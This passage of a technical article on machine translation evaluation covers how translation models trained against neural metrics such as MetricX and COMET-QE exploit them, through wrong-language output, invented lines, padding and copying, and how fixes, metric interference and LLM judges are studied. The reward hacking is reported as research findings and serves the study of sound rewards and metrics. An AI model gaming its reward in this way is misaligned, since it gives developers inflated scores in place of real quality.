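so 7.7% of the selected translations have the fault. If the next version of the model reproduces that share, the selection after it will contain 47%, and the one after that 99%. Real models change more gradually, but selection multiplies a rare fault in the same way. A developer who checks a sample of outputs early on may therefore find nothing wrong.

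He and colleagues trained translation models with COMET-QE as the reward. In three of the four settings they tested, the COMET-QE score rose while BLEURT fell. In the worst setting, they trained NLLB-200-1.3B on four directions among English, Ukrainian and Czech. Its average COMET score rose by 2.4 points while BLEURT dropped by 18.0, even though COMET, unlike COMET-QE, compares the output with a reference. When they read the outputs, they found severe wrong-language errors.

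Their remedy was a filter that gave a score of minus infinity to any output that was far too long or too short for the source, or that a language identifier found to be in the wrong language, so RAFT never selected it. With the filter, the same model gained 8.1 points on COMET and 6.6 on BLEURT. The reward usually grew more slowly than before, and in one setting it fell while BLEURT rose. Professional translators judged the output of a model trained with the filter to be better than or equal to that of its starting point in 92.5% of cases for English to Chinese and 87.3% for Chinese to English. These figures include ties, so they show that the training seldom did harm, but not how often it helped.

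The filter can't catch fluent, invented content of a normal length in the right language. He et al. acknowledge this and add that language identifiers are unreliable for languages with very little text. Their filter would catch the five whisky rules but probably not the extra German clause about disobeying orders.

Collapse is not inevitable. In *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models*, Ramos, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) trained models for English to German and English to French with COMET or COMET-QE as the reward, and they report higher scores on both lexical and neural metrics. They first used COMET-QE to select good training pairs from the large WMT corpora, keeping 500,000 of 4.5 million for German and 300,000 of more than 40 million for French. They also generated translations by beam search, which looks for highly probable outputs, rather than by random sampling. Both choices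 probably reduced the number of bizarre candidates that the reward could reinforce. A model trained to translate into only one language is also less likely to produce text in another language and receive a high score for it.

### WALAR's repaired reward

Liu and colleagues kept MetricX in WALAR's reward and added two checks:

$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} -25 & \text{if } y \text{ is in the wrong language} \\ \text{MetricX}(x,y) + 20\,F_1(x,y') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

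Here x is the source, y is the output, and y′ is the output after a program has masked any passages in another language. MetricX contributes between −25 and 0. F₁ measures how well the words of the source and the output match up, and is normally between 0 and 1. The reward for an output in the right language therefore can't fall below −25, and is usually much higher.

To calculate F₁, a multilingual model called BGE-M3 represents each word in its context as a list of numbers. A source word and an output word form a pair if their similarity, expressed as a share of the word's similarity to all words on the other side, exceeds 0.001 in both directions. For m source words, n output words and a pairs, the precision is a/n and the recall is a/m. Combining them in the usual way gives

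$$F_1 = \frac{2a}{m+n}$$

Suppose both texts have ten words and eight word pairs link them. F₁ is then 0.8, which adds 16 points to the reward. If the model appends ten invented words that match nothing, F₁ falls to 16/30, or 0.53, and the bonus falls to 10.7. If the model leaves out half of its translation, leaving five words and four pairs, F₁ is 8/15, also 0.53. Either fault lowers the bonus by 5.3 points, and a higher MetricX score is unlikely to make up for that loss.

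As printed, the formula counts pairs, and a source word can form a pair with both copies of a repeated translation. If ten source words match ten output words perfectly, F₁ is 1. If the model writes the translation twice, there may be 20 pairs, and F₁ becomes 40/30, or 1.33. The term could then reward the repetition it seems designed to prevent. Liu and colleagues saw no such repetition in the larger models, so the flaw may not have affected their results, but it could matter to someone who applies the reward to a small model.

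The alignment term also rewarded copying, because a word copied from the source matches itself perfectly. Liu and colleagues found that this could lead to translations containing source words, and that their language identifier, GlotLID, often failed to detect the mixture. They therefore added MaskLID, which finds and masks foreign passages, so that copied words no longer earn alignment points.

The fixed score of −25 has a strong effect in GRPO, which compares each output with the others in its group. If seven of eight translations score 10 and the eighth is in the wrong language, the seven each get an advantage of +0.38 and the eighth gets −2.65. The low score also raises the group's standard deviation to 11.6, so a one-point difference among the other seven would change their advantages by only 0.09. In such a group, the model learns mainly to use the right language and very little about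 which translation is best.

### What each term contributed

Liu and colleagues trained LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca first with parts of the reward and then with all of it. They tested each version on translation into and out of seven languages: English, Arabic, Turkish, Hindi, Russian, Chinese and Swahili. An asterisk after a metric's name means outputs in the wrong language received the lowest possible score.

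| Training reward | Wrong language | Mean length (tokens) | spBLEU, out of / into the seven | xCOMET*, out of / into the seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.67% | 83 | 15.73 / 18.81 | 65.73 / 69.46 |
| MetricX only | 92.43% | 40 | 1.47 / 3.27 | 0.01 / 0.13 |
| MetricX and language check | 3.96% | 79 | 12.38 / 13.71 | 70.84 / 72.95 |
| Full reward | 4.44% | 65 | 18.11 / 20.87 | 70.25 / 72.43 |

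The model trained on MetricX alone averaged 40 tokens (second row), while the references averaged 62. This difference can't measure how much content the model left out, because nearly all of its output was in the wrong language, and the number of tokens needed for the same content varies greatly between languages. The xCOMET* scores of almost zero follow largely but not entirely from the asterisk rule. If the remaining 7.57% of outputs had scored 60 on average, the overall score would have been about 4.5. Either those outputs were also very poor, or most of them were in languages that xCOMET doesn't support.

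Adding the language check solved the wrong-language problem and raised xCOMET* by 5.11 points over the starting model for translation out of the seven languages, but spBLEU fell by 3.35. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to over-translation, and the trained model's outputs did average 79 tokens, far more than the references' 62. However, the starting model's outputs were even longer, at 83 tokens, and had a higher spBLEU, so average length alone doesn't explain the drop. Perhaps a few extremely long outputs raised the starting model's average, while the trained model padded many translations a little, but we can't tell from the published averages.

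With the alignment term added, the mean length fell to 65 tokens and spBLEU rose above its starting value. In Liu and colleagues' results, xCOMET* was slightly higher without the alignment term in both directions, although they write that the full reward did best on both metrics. A developer who relied on xCOMET* alone would therefore have released the version without the term, which averaged 79 tokens per translation and had a much lower spBLEU.

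The choice of 20 as the weight for the alignment term raises the same difficulty. Liu and colleagues tried six weights on a validation set, always with the language check in place. These are the averages over both directions:

| Weight of the alignment term | spBLEU | MetricX* | xCOMET* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.88 | −4.38 | 73.58 |
| 5 | 18.32 | −4.82 | 73.99 |
| 10 | 19.21 | −5.17 | 73.44 |
| 15 | 19.55 | −5.15 | 72.85 |
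| 20 | 19.71 | −5.27 | 72.53 |
| 25 | 16.66 | −5.35 | 71.09 |

When the weight on the alignment term rose from 0 to 20, MetricX* worsened by 0.89 points while spBLEU rose by 6.83. The two metrics rank the models in opposite order, so one ranking must be wrong. Liu and colleagues trusted spBLEU because it follows fixed rules that also apply to languages with little training data, and because training on one neural metric may inflate scores on others. The output lengths support their choice, since the model trained without the alignment term produced translations far longer than the references.

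spBLEU is a biased measure here because the alignment term favours word-for-word translation, which may increase overlap with a reference even where a freer version would be just as good. About 80% of the spBLEU gain had occurred by weight 5, where xCOMET* was highest. From there to weight 20, spBLEU rose by only 1.39 points and both neural metrics got worse. The evidence therefore strongly supports including the alignment term but only weakly supports a weight of 20 over 5.

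### Retraining the reward model

Length limits, language checks and word alignment each address a fault that someone has already noticed. In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried a more general approach for translating colloquial Chinese video subtitles into English. They first trained a reward model to prefer translations by GPT-4o over those by Qwen2.5-7B-Chat, the smaller model they wanted to improve. The reward model told the two apart with 99.5% accuracy. But when they trained Qwen on its scores, Qwen began to translate lines that were not in the source. The reward kept rising, and translation lengths showed no significant abnormality, so a length filter might not have helped.

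They compared the reward model's scores with grades from GPT-4o. By GPT-4o's grades, the gap between Qwen's translations and the stronger ones first narrowed and then widened. This matches the pattern that Gao and colleagues attribute to output leaving the range where the proxy is reliable. The reward model had seen only Qwen's original mistakes, and training had moved Qwen to a different kind of output. The 99.5% was therefore a poor guide to how the reward model would perform during training, since it was measured on the kind of text that training would make rarer.

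In each round of RIVAL, Li and colleagues train the translator on the reward model's scores, collect its new translations, and retrain the reward model to tell these from GPT-4o's. They mix in some translations from earlier rounds so that the reward model can still detect old faults. If the translator has started to invent lines, the new training data include those lines in the translations ranked below GPT-4o's, and the reward model can learn to score them lower without anyone having described the fault.

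The results for subtitles were mixed. Average grades from GPT-4o, whose own translations received 4.00, were as follows:

| Version | GPT-4o grade | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 3.13 | 64.03 |
| Qwen trained directly on GPT-4o's translations | 3.46 | 65.89 |
| RIVAL, first round | 3.26 | 65.22 |
| RIVAL, second round | 3.68 | 66.27 |
| RIVAL, third round | 3.53 | 66.49 |

The second round overtook direct training, but in the third the grade fell while CometKiwi still rose slightly. Li and colleagues attribute this to the very large number of ways a translator can change its output, which a simple preference for one translation over another does little to constrain. They therefore also trained the reward model to predict a translation's BLEU score from the source and the output, so it needs no reference during the translator's training. With this addition, both BLEU and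 CometKiwi rose in every round on WMT news data. For English to Chinese, BLEU rose from 34.76 to 38.62 and then 39.39.

The unstable run used subtitles and the stable one used news, so the comparison doesn't establish that predicting BLEU removed the instability. BLEU was also part of what the second reward model had learned to predict, so the rise in BLEU is weaker evidence than the rise in CometKiwi. For English to German, which the training didn't cover, BLEU fell with each round, from 27.23 before training to 25.25 after the third. Unlike a fixed filter, retraining also needs new data every round, namely translations from the model in training and, for each of them, a translation from a stronger system or a person. Stronger systems and human translators are hard to find for many of the languages in WALAR's test.

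## Why a second automatic metric can repeat the first one's mistake

Developers who have optimised a system with one metric often evaluate it with another that they did not use in training. If a model trained on MetricX also scores higher on xCOMET, that is good confirmation of the gain only if the two metrics make different mistakes. In WALAR's ablation, however, xCOMET missed the same over-translation that MetricX had encouraged.

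### Direct and indirect interference

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, use the name metric interference for cases where developers use the same metric, or related ones, both to optimise a system and to evaluate it. Normally a metric M scores an output h(x) that owes nothing to any metric, given the source x and the reference r:

$$\hat{q} = M(x, h(x), r)$$

Under interference, the output already depends on a metric M′:

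$$\hat{q} = M(x, h(x; M'), r)$$

M′ can be M itself or a metric with similar errors.

Interference is direct when a metric picks among a model's finished outputs, as in reranking and MBR decoding. It is indirect when a metric influences the model's weights, through the choice of training data or through tuning. WALAR uses MetricX as a reward, so its interference is indirect. Pombal and colleagues expected direct interference to distort scores more, and in their experiments MBR decoding distorted them more than data filtering did. They did not test preference training or reinforcement learning, so the size of the effect for a reward like WALAR's is still unknown.

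A system can suffer interference and still improve. The term only means that the score has stopped being an independent measurement of the output.

The usual remedy is to evaluate with a metric that wasn't used in the optimisation. Pombal and colleagues point out that researchers who do this assume, often without saying so, that the two metrics agree only because both follow human judgment, not because they share errors. They doubt that this holds for translation, since most neural metrics have similar training data and architectures. COMET-22 and CometKiwi-22 even start from the same pretrained model, XLM-RoBERTa-large, according to *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team on its translation models.

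### What a shared error does to the second score

Let M be the metric used for optimisation and J the one used for evaluation. Both equal quality plus an error:

$$M = Q + e \qquad J = Q + f$$

Suppose again that the errors are independent of quality and that all the variables are jointly normal. If a developer selects translations whose M is on average m points higher than before, Gao and colleagues' formula gives the expected gain in quality. The expected gain in J is m times the covariance of J and M, divided by the variance of M. That covariance is Var(Q) plus whatever the two errors share, so the gains are

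$$\Delta Q = m\,\frac{\text{Var}(Q)}{\text{Var}(M)} \qquad \Delta J = m\,\frac{\text{Var}(Q) + \text{Cov}(e,f)}{\text{Var}(M)}$$

With Var(Q), Var(e) and Var(f) all equal to 1, Var(M) is 2. The table shows what happens when selection raises M by 2 points.

| Covariance of the errors | Gain in M | Gain in J | True gain in Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (identical errors) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
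| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| −1 (opposite errors) | 2 | 0 | 1 |

When the covariance is 0, J measures the true gain correctly, even though it is no more accurate than M on a single translation. Its errors are unrelated to the selection, so they cancel out in the average. When the covariance is 0.5, J overstates the gain by half. The ratio of measured to true gain is 1 + Cov(e,f)/Var(Q), which doesn't depend on m, so J overstates the gain by the same proportion whether optimisation is light or heavy.

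Averaging several metrics of the same kind doesn't help. If ten metrics each have an error covariance of 0.5 with M, their average does too, so it still shows a gain of 1.5. Averaging one metric at 0.5 with another at −0.5 would give exactly 1, but only because the two biases happen to be equally large.

The correlation between two metrics gives some indication of whether they share errors. If their errors are independent, it equals the product of each metric's correlation with quality. In the example, each metric correlates with quality at 0.71, so independent errors would give a correlation of 0.5 between the metrics, while an error covariance of 0.5 gives 0.75. Pombal and colleagues report a correlation of 0.75 between COMET and BLEURT on single segments. If these metrics were equally good and their errors independent, each would have to correlate with quality at 0.87. The nearest comparable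 figure for COMET in *Hy-MT3* is 0.61, for differences between translations that people rated at WMT26. Noise in the human ratings lowers that figure by an unknown amount, so it is likely but not certain that COMET and BLEURT share errors.

Training can also increase the covariance, because a model may start to produce outputs that were rare or absent before. The Korean translation of the gymnastics sentence, for example, scored well on both MetricX and xCOMET. If ordinary system output contains almost no such translations, a correlation measured on that output will not reveal the weakness the two metrics share.

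### Metrics that choose the training data

Pombal and colleagues studied indirect interference by training Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, on data that different metrics had selected. From a pool of 10 million sentence pairs, they chose 80,000 in four ways: at random, or by taking the pairs that scored highest on CometKiwi, xCOMET or MetricX, all without references. The selections hardly overlapped, which suggests that the metrics favour different properties. These are the scores for English to Chinese on the WMT23 test set, where lower is better for MetricX only:

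| Training data chosen by | chrF | BLEU | COMET | CometKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 24.36 | 21.70 | 76.78 | 67.79 | 70.19 | 3.78 |
| CometKiwi | 26.57 | 26.16 | 79.28 | 72.99 | 74.35 | 2.86 |
| xCOMET | 26.13 | 24.16 | 77.51 | 68.54 | 75.27 | 2.97 |
| MetricX | 24.04 | 23.07 | 78.74 | 72.08 | 74.85 | 2.66 |

CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX each gave their best score to the model trained on the data that metric had selected. xCOMET and MetricX selected the data without a reference, but the table shows scores from the versions that use one, so adding a reference for the evaluation didn't remove the bias. Liu and colleagues made the same switch with WALAR, so the switch alone is no reason to trust their MetricX gain.

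Filtering probably helped, because all three filtered models beat the random baseline on almost every metric, including BLEU, which has little in common with neural metrics. The best filter is much harder to identify. The xCOMET filter raised xCOMET by 5.08 points but CometKiwi by only 0.75, and it slightly lowered BLEURT.

Pombal and colleagues conclude that interference makes it hard to identify the best filter. For English to Chinese, however, CometKiwi has the strongest support from metrics that were not used to select data. Three of these, chrF, BLEU and BLEURT, all gave their highest score to the model trained on the data CometKiwi selected. BLEURT may share some of CometKiwi's errors, but chrF and BLEU are unlikely to share many.

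### Metrics that choose the translation

For direct interference, the experiment used Tower-v2-7B, a translation model from the company Unbabel. The baseline was greedy decoding, in which the model takes the most probable next piece of text at every step. For MBR decoding, Pombal and colleagues sampled 20 candidates for each sentence and used one of four metrics to choose among them. These are the results for English to Chinese with three of the four:

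| Decoding | chrF | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 43.23 | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 87.27 | 1.40 |
| MBR with COMET | 39.75 | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 87.95 | 1.30 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 38.91 | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 87.61 | 1.29 |
| MBR with chrF | 43.45 | 43.97 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 | 86.76 | 1.42 |

MBR decoding with COMET raised COMET from 87.22 to 88.38 while chrF fell from 43.23 to 39.75. CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX also improved, so checking the result with any of them would have seemed to confirm the gain. BLEURT fell slightly, but in the other three language directions every pair of neural metrics agreed. Results were similar with a pool of 50 candidates and with the 70-billion-parameter version of Tower-v2, and the same pattern appeared when language-model judges chose the translations.

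Part of the gain is probably real. Pombal and colleagues cite several human evaluations in which decoding with quality metrics consistently beat the alternatives, including greedy decoding. It is unclear how much of the 1.16 points comes from those better translations. Under a published conversion from metric differences to human preferences, a COMET gain of more than one point would mean that people prefer the winning system more than 90% of the time. Pombal and colleagues think interference makes this an overestimate, because the conversion is based on systems without interference.

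They then looked at single segments, starting with a comparison without interference. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter model with the 70-billion one, both with greedy decoding, moved COMET and chrF in the same direction on more than 70% of segments. When they instead kept the small model and switched to MBR with COMET, the two metrics still moved together on about 63% of segments, but COMET rose while chrF fell on roughly 33%. Where chrF didn't change, COMET still rose by almost 2 points on average. MBR with BLEURT shifted COMET similarly but less, as the derivation would predict for a metric that shares some but not all of COMET's errors.

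The disagreement between the two averages therefore comes from a minority of segments. A developer with a small budget for human raters could start with these segments, since they are the most likely to reveal a fault that COMET misses. But a fair estimate of the system's overall gain requires a random sample, because the translations on which the metrics agree may also have changed in quality.

A disagreement between COMET and chrF doesn't prove that COMET is wrong, so Pombal and colleagues repeated the comparison with human scores from WMT24 for English to Chinese. They compared GPT-4, the best system by human evaluation, with four other systems that had not used COMET, then compared Tower-v2-70B, which had used COMET for MBR decoding, with the same four. As in the chrF comparison, the relation between COMET differences and human differences was distorted for Tower-v2, with COMET favouring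 it more than the human scores did.

This is the most direct evidence that the distortion concerns quality and is not just a disagreement between two programs. But GPT-4 and Tower-v2 differ in much more than their decoding, and COMET might have overrated Tower-v2's style even without MBR. Comparing human ratings of Tower-v2's greedy and MBR translations would separate the two effects. Pombal and colleagues note that there is too little human evaluation data for studies of this kind.

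### Predicting what the score would have been

Pombal and colleagues also propose a correction, MintAdjust, which replaces the inflated score with a prediction from other metrics and needs no human ratings. To correct COMET for Tower-v2, they took the model's greedy translations, which COMET had not influenced, and scored each one with COMET, chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX. They then trained a random forest, a method that averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the COMET score from the other four. In the evaluation, the predicted score replaces the actual COMET score for every segment of every system.

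If COMET gives a translation 92, but ordinary translations with the same four other scores usually get 88 from COMET, the adjusted score will be close to 88. The extra points might reflect a real merit that only COMET detects, but if COMET was used to help choose the system, they are more likely to be inflation.

The method's weakness is that the other metrics may be inflated too. If xCOMET were the only input, the adjusted score would be little more than a rescaled xCOMET score and would repeat most of its mistakes. Pombal and colleagues acknowledge this and hope that using many varied metrics will dilute the bias of each.

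They tested MintAdjust on WMT24, which has human ratings for 11 language pairs, and considered only comparisons between Tower-v2 with MBR decoding and another system. Their measure was soft pairwise accuracy (SPA):

$$\text{SPA} = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{(i,j) \in P} \left(1 - \left|p^{h}_{ij} - p^{m}_{ij}\right|\right)$$

P is the set of system pairs. The two p-values come from statistical tests of whether system i is better than system j, one based on human ratings and the other on the metric's scores. If the human p-value is 0.05 and the metric's is 0.10, the pair counts 0.95. If the metric's p-value is instead 0.95, equally strong evidence for the opposite result, the pair counts 0.10. A metric whose p-value was always 0.5, favoring neither system, would score at least 0.5.

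The second column of figures covers only the comparisons with three strong systems, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Metric | All systems | Strong systems |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.5958 | 0.4556 |
| CometKiwi | 0.8219 | 0.6476 |
| xCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| COMET, unadjusted | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| COMET with MintAdjust | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

MintAdjust's correction gained only 0.0001 across all systems and 0.0071 among the strong ones. There are only 32 comparisons among the strong systems, with three rivals in each of 11 language pairs, minus one because Gemini was unavailable for Icelandic. A gain of 0.0071 is therefore equivalent to about a quarter of one comparison changing from completely wrong to completely right. On single translations, the share ordered correctly was 0.4956 with MintAdjust and 0.4955 with plain COMET.

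Among the unadjusted metrics, COMET ranked Tower-v2 slightly more accurately than CometKiwi, xCOMET or MetricX did, even though Tower-v2's translations had been chosen using COMET. Switching to one of the other three would therefore not have made Tower-v2's ranking more accurate.

Other versions of MintAdjust did better. Pombal and colleagues tried 18, combining six sets of input metrics with three sources of training translations, and the best reached 0.8656 over all systems. It used only reference-based metrics and learned from the translations of all the other systems. The best of 18 results on one test set is likely to be partly luck, just as the highest-scoring of many translations is likely to be overrated. But the advantage of the reference-based set is probably not luck alone, because it came first with all three training sources and a reference adds information that the system under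 test had no part in producing.

### Falling back on lexical metrics

Lexical metrics such as chrF and spBLEU are not trained on human ratings, so their errors differ from those that neural metrics may share, but they still depend on the optimisation. Lexical metrics penalise valid rewording, and MBR decoding with COMET often picks a candidate worded less like the reference. In the terms of the derivation, the covariance of the errors is then negative and chrF understates the gain. If it is negative enough, chrF falls while quality rises. We therefore can't conclude from the drop from 43.23 to 39.75 that the translations got worse. Pombal and colleagues also suspect a bias of this kind and leave its size to future work.

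Their WMT24 results show that chrF can differ greatly from human judgment. Its SPA of 0.5958 was by far the lowest of the metrics they compared. Among the strong systems its SPA was 0.4556, lower than that of a metric that never favored either system in a pair. MintAdjust also did worse when its only inputs were lexical metrics, scoring between 0.60 and 0.65.

However, every one of those comparisons involved a system that COMET had moved away from the reference wording, which is the situation least favourable to chrF. For WMT26, chrF did much better. *Hy-MT3* reproduces these results from the findings of that year's shared task on translation quality evaluation, averaged over eight language directions:

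| Metric | System level (SPA) | Segment level (correlation of differences) |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| spBLEU | 0.885 | 0.566 |
| COMET-22 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.822 | 0.540 |
| CometKiwi-22 | 0.724 | 0.426 |

At the system level, both lexical metrics agreed with people better than the three neural ones, and the best evaluators built on large language models reached about 0.92. The figures for 2024 and 2026 cover different systems and languages, so the rise from 0.60 to 0.89 doesn't mean that chrF has improved. But the general claim that lexical metrics agree poorly with people no longer holds.

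The references may explain part of chrF's good result. In its plans for the 2026 task, WMT (2026) encouraged translators to produce references by correcting machine translations. Such references keep much of the machine's wording, so a good system loses fewer points for its choice of words. Interference may also have contributed. If many entrants had optimised their systems with neural metrics, those metrics' scores would have become less reliable, while chrF's would have suffered less. CometKiwi's last place fits this, since developers often use QE metrics for reranking, but CometKiwi also lacked the references that the other four metrics had. The published averages can't show which explanation is right.

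After a system has been optimised with a neural metric, a rise in chrF is more informative to its developer than a fall. The optimisation tends to lower chrF even when the translations are good, so a rise has happened despite this tendency. A fall could mean either worse translations or different wording. This argument is weaker if the reward itself favours overlap with a reference, as WALAR's alignment term may.

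### Automatic and human rankings at WMT

The annual WMT competition is a practical test of metrics because its organisers can compare automatic and human rankings of dozens of systems. In 2024, Tower-v2 with COMET-based MBR decoding came first in the automatic ranking for all 11 language pairs, but human raters didn't confirm this result. For English to Chinese, for example, they ranked GPT-4 first.

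The organisers produced that ranking with AutoRank, using MetricX-XL and CometKiwi-XL rather than COMET. AutoRank rescales each metric's average scores to run from 1 to the number of systems, then averages the results. This was sound by the usual advice, since neither metric had been used to choose Tower-v2's translations. But both are neural metrics, and averaging them could do little about any errors that both shared with COMET.

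Tower-v2 may have been a very good system and still gained a few places it didn't deserve, because the true differences at the top of a ranking are small enough for a modest bias to decide the order. The SPA figures are consistent with this. Every neural metric was much less accurate when it compared Tower-v2 with strong systems than when it compared Tower-v2 with the whole field.

A year later, the organisers published an automatic ranking before the human one. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that the automatic ranking may favour systems that use QE reranking or MBR decoding, and says that the official ranking, based on human evaluation, will replace it. Gemini 2.5 had the most wins in the human evaluation, followed by an OpenAI model, according to a summary by Dranch, *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* (2025). But the organisers collected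 human ratings for only half of the 30 language pairs, so nobody could check whether the bias had changed the order for the other half.

The organisers can also introduce bias by using metrics to decide which systems the raters see. If they drop the lowest-scoring systems before human evaluation, they may drop a good system whose wording the metrics underrate. The human ranking can then correct the order of the remaining systems, but it can't restore the one that was dropped.

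For 2026, WMT planned to have people rate all submissions except obviously broken ones, rather than first eliminating systems with low automatic scores. It also decided against a preliminary automatic ranking. To make the human evaluation affordable, the organisers planned to choose dynamically which translations raters would see, and to show raters competing translations together, as in Contrastive ESA. The conference programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page lists the findings under the subtitle "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale".

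Replacing metrics with language-model judges would still have left a need for human raters, because some entrants now optimise against judges too. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry that generates a pool of translations for each segment, then has language models compare them in pairs and vote for the best.

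## How a language model grades a translation, and how often people agree

A neural metric learns its scale from thousands of human ratings. A judge is a general-purpose language model that receives the scale in a written instruction, the prompt, along with the source and the translation. A researcher can change what the judge looks for just by rewriting the prompt.

### What the prompt asks for

Kocmi and Federmann introduced GEMBA, a widely used set of prompts, in *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality* (2023). One of them, GEMBA-DA (for "direct assessment"), asks for a single score. In *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) adapted this prompt to the instructions that human raters received that year for Error Span Annotation (ESA). Their version describes four points on a scale from 0 to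 100, where 0 is a broken or poor translation, 33 a flawed one with significant issues, 66 a good one with only minor issues, and 100 a perfect one. The judge must answer with only a whole number.

Unlike MetricX's input, the prompt names the target language, so a judge at least has the information it needs to penalise a Korean answer to a request for Chinese. The prompt shares only its scale with ESA. The judge has to give a score straight away, without first marking the errors as an ESA rater does.

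Other prompts ask the judge to list the errors with their severity, and a program then calculates the score. For its 2026 evaluation task, WMT (2026) set this conversion:

$$\text{score} = \max(0,\; 100 - 10 \cdot \text{major errors} - 2.5 \cdot \text{minor errors})$$

A single major error that covers the whole segment brings the score to 0. A judge can't mark words that are missing from the translation, so the answer format has a separate field for omissions.

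Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, use the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano" ("We don't speak Italian") as an illustration. The translation is "I don't speak Spanish!", and their sample score is 25. Suppose that a judge asked for errors marks "I" and "Spanish" as major and the exclamation mark as minor:

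| Method | Judge's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct score | 25 | 25 out of 100 |
| Error spans, WMT26 weights | Two major errors, one minor | 77.5 out of 100 |
| Error spans, WMT26 weights | One major error covering the sentence | 0 out of 100 |
| Error spans, MQM weights | Two major errors, one minor punctuation error | 10.1 penalty points, where 25 is worst |

A score of 77.5 would be better than "good" on the ESA scale, yet the translation gets both the speaker and the language wrong. The formula deducts the same amount for an error in a four-word text as in a hundred-word one, so it suits long paragraphs better than short sentences. The result also depends heavily on whether the judge marks two words or the whole sentence. However, a bilingual reader can check each marked error, while a score of 25 on its own comes with no reasons to check.

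Pairwise prompts show the judge the source and two translations and ask which is better. A system's result is the share of comparisons it wins. This method can reveal a small difference between two translations that would both score 85, but like pairwise preference among human raters, it gives no absolute grade. Large competitions also require many comparisons, because 20 systems form 190 pairs per segment. Comparing one model before and after training requires only one pair per segment.

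### Measuring agreement between judges and raters

Researchers test a judge by running it on translations that people have already rated. At the system level, WMT uses soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), the measure applied to Tower-v2 in the previous section. For each pair of systems, SPA compares a p-value from the human scores with a p-value from the judge's scores.

This invented example shows where the p-values come from. Systems A and B translated the same four segments, and each entry is A's score minus B's.

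| | Human raters | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segment 1 | +20 | +10 | −10 |
| Segment 2 | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| Segment 3 | +5 | −5 | +5 |
| Segment 4 | −5 | −5 | −10 |
| Average | +7.5 | +2.5 | −1.25 |
| p-value | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| SPA for this pair | – | 0.81 | 0.50 |

If the two systems were equally good, each difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign. Four differences allow 16 combinations of signs, and the p-value is the share of combinations whose average is at least as high as the real one. For the human scores, that share is 3 of 16. Real test sets have too many combinations to list, so WMT draws 1,000 at random.

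Ordinary pairwise accuracy depends only on whether the judge and the raters favour the same system, so Judge 1 would get full marks and Judge 2 none. Under SPA, Judge 2 gets half marks because its preference for B is slight and the human evidence for A is also weak. Lavie and colleagues calculated both measures on the 2025 data and got very similar values, but SPA sorted the evaluators into 20 statistically distinct groups and pairwise accuracy into only 10.

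At the segment level, researchers compare every pair of translations of the same source. Accuracy is the share of pairs on which the judge and the raters agree whether the first translation is better than, worse than or equal to the second. Neural metrics almost never give two translations the same score, so they would miss nearly every human tie. In *Ties Matter* (2023), Deutsch, Foster and Freitag therefore count small score differences as ties, using for each metric the threshold that gives it the highest accuracy.

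Suppose that raters give three translations 90, 90 and 60, and a metric gives them 0.91, 0.89 and 0.70. Without a threshold, the metric gets two of the three pairs right. If differences below a threshold of 0.05 count as ties, it gets all three right. A judge that gives all three translations 80 gets only the tie right, and a threshold can't improve this result because it can only add ties.

### The WMT25 evaluation task

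The WMT26 conference takes place at the end of October 2026, and *Hy-MT3* quotes only averages over eight language directions from the WMT26 findings. The 2025 results are much more detailed.

Lavie and colleagues compared 48 evaluators on 16 language pairs, with translations from about 20 systems in each. Thirteen pairs were from English, into languages including Italian, Japanese, Egyptian Arabic, Bhojpuri and Maasai. The others were Czech to German, Czech to Ukrainian and Japanese to Chinese. Raters used MQM for English–Korean and Japanese–Chinese, and ESA for the rest. All pairs except English–Italian and English–Maasai had reference translations. The organisers chose source texts that are hard to translate and collected ratings only for the half of the inputs on which the systems' translations differed most.

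Twelve general-purpose models served as judges in the task, using the ESA-style prompt with no examples and no references. None was a Gemini model. Google entered MetricX-25 and the error-marking model GemSpanEval, both built on Gemma 3, a family of smaller open models. Gemini 2.5 Pro competed as a translator. The task therefore provides no figure for how well Gemini judges translations.

These are selected results for the 14 pairs with references:

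| Evaluator | Uses a reference | System level (SPA) | Segment level (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as judge | No | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | Yes | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| TASER-No-Ref | No | 0.833 | 0.499 |
| Claude 4 as judge | No | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| Command A as judge | No | 0.812 | 0.382 |
| GEMBA-v2 | No | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| YiSi-1 | Yes | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Yes | 0.789 | 0.554 |
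| BERTScore | Yes | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| MetricX-25-Ref | Yes | 0.727 | 0.539 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| CometKiwi-22 | No | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| Sentinel-src | No | 0.509 | 0.193 |

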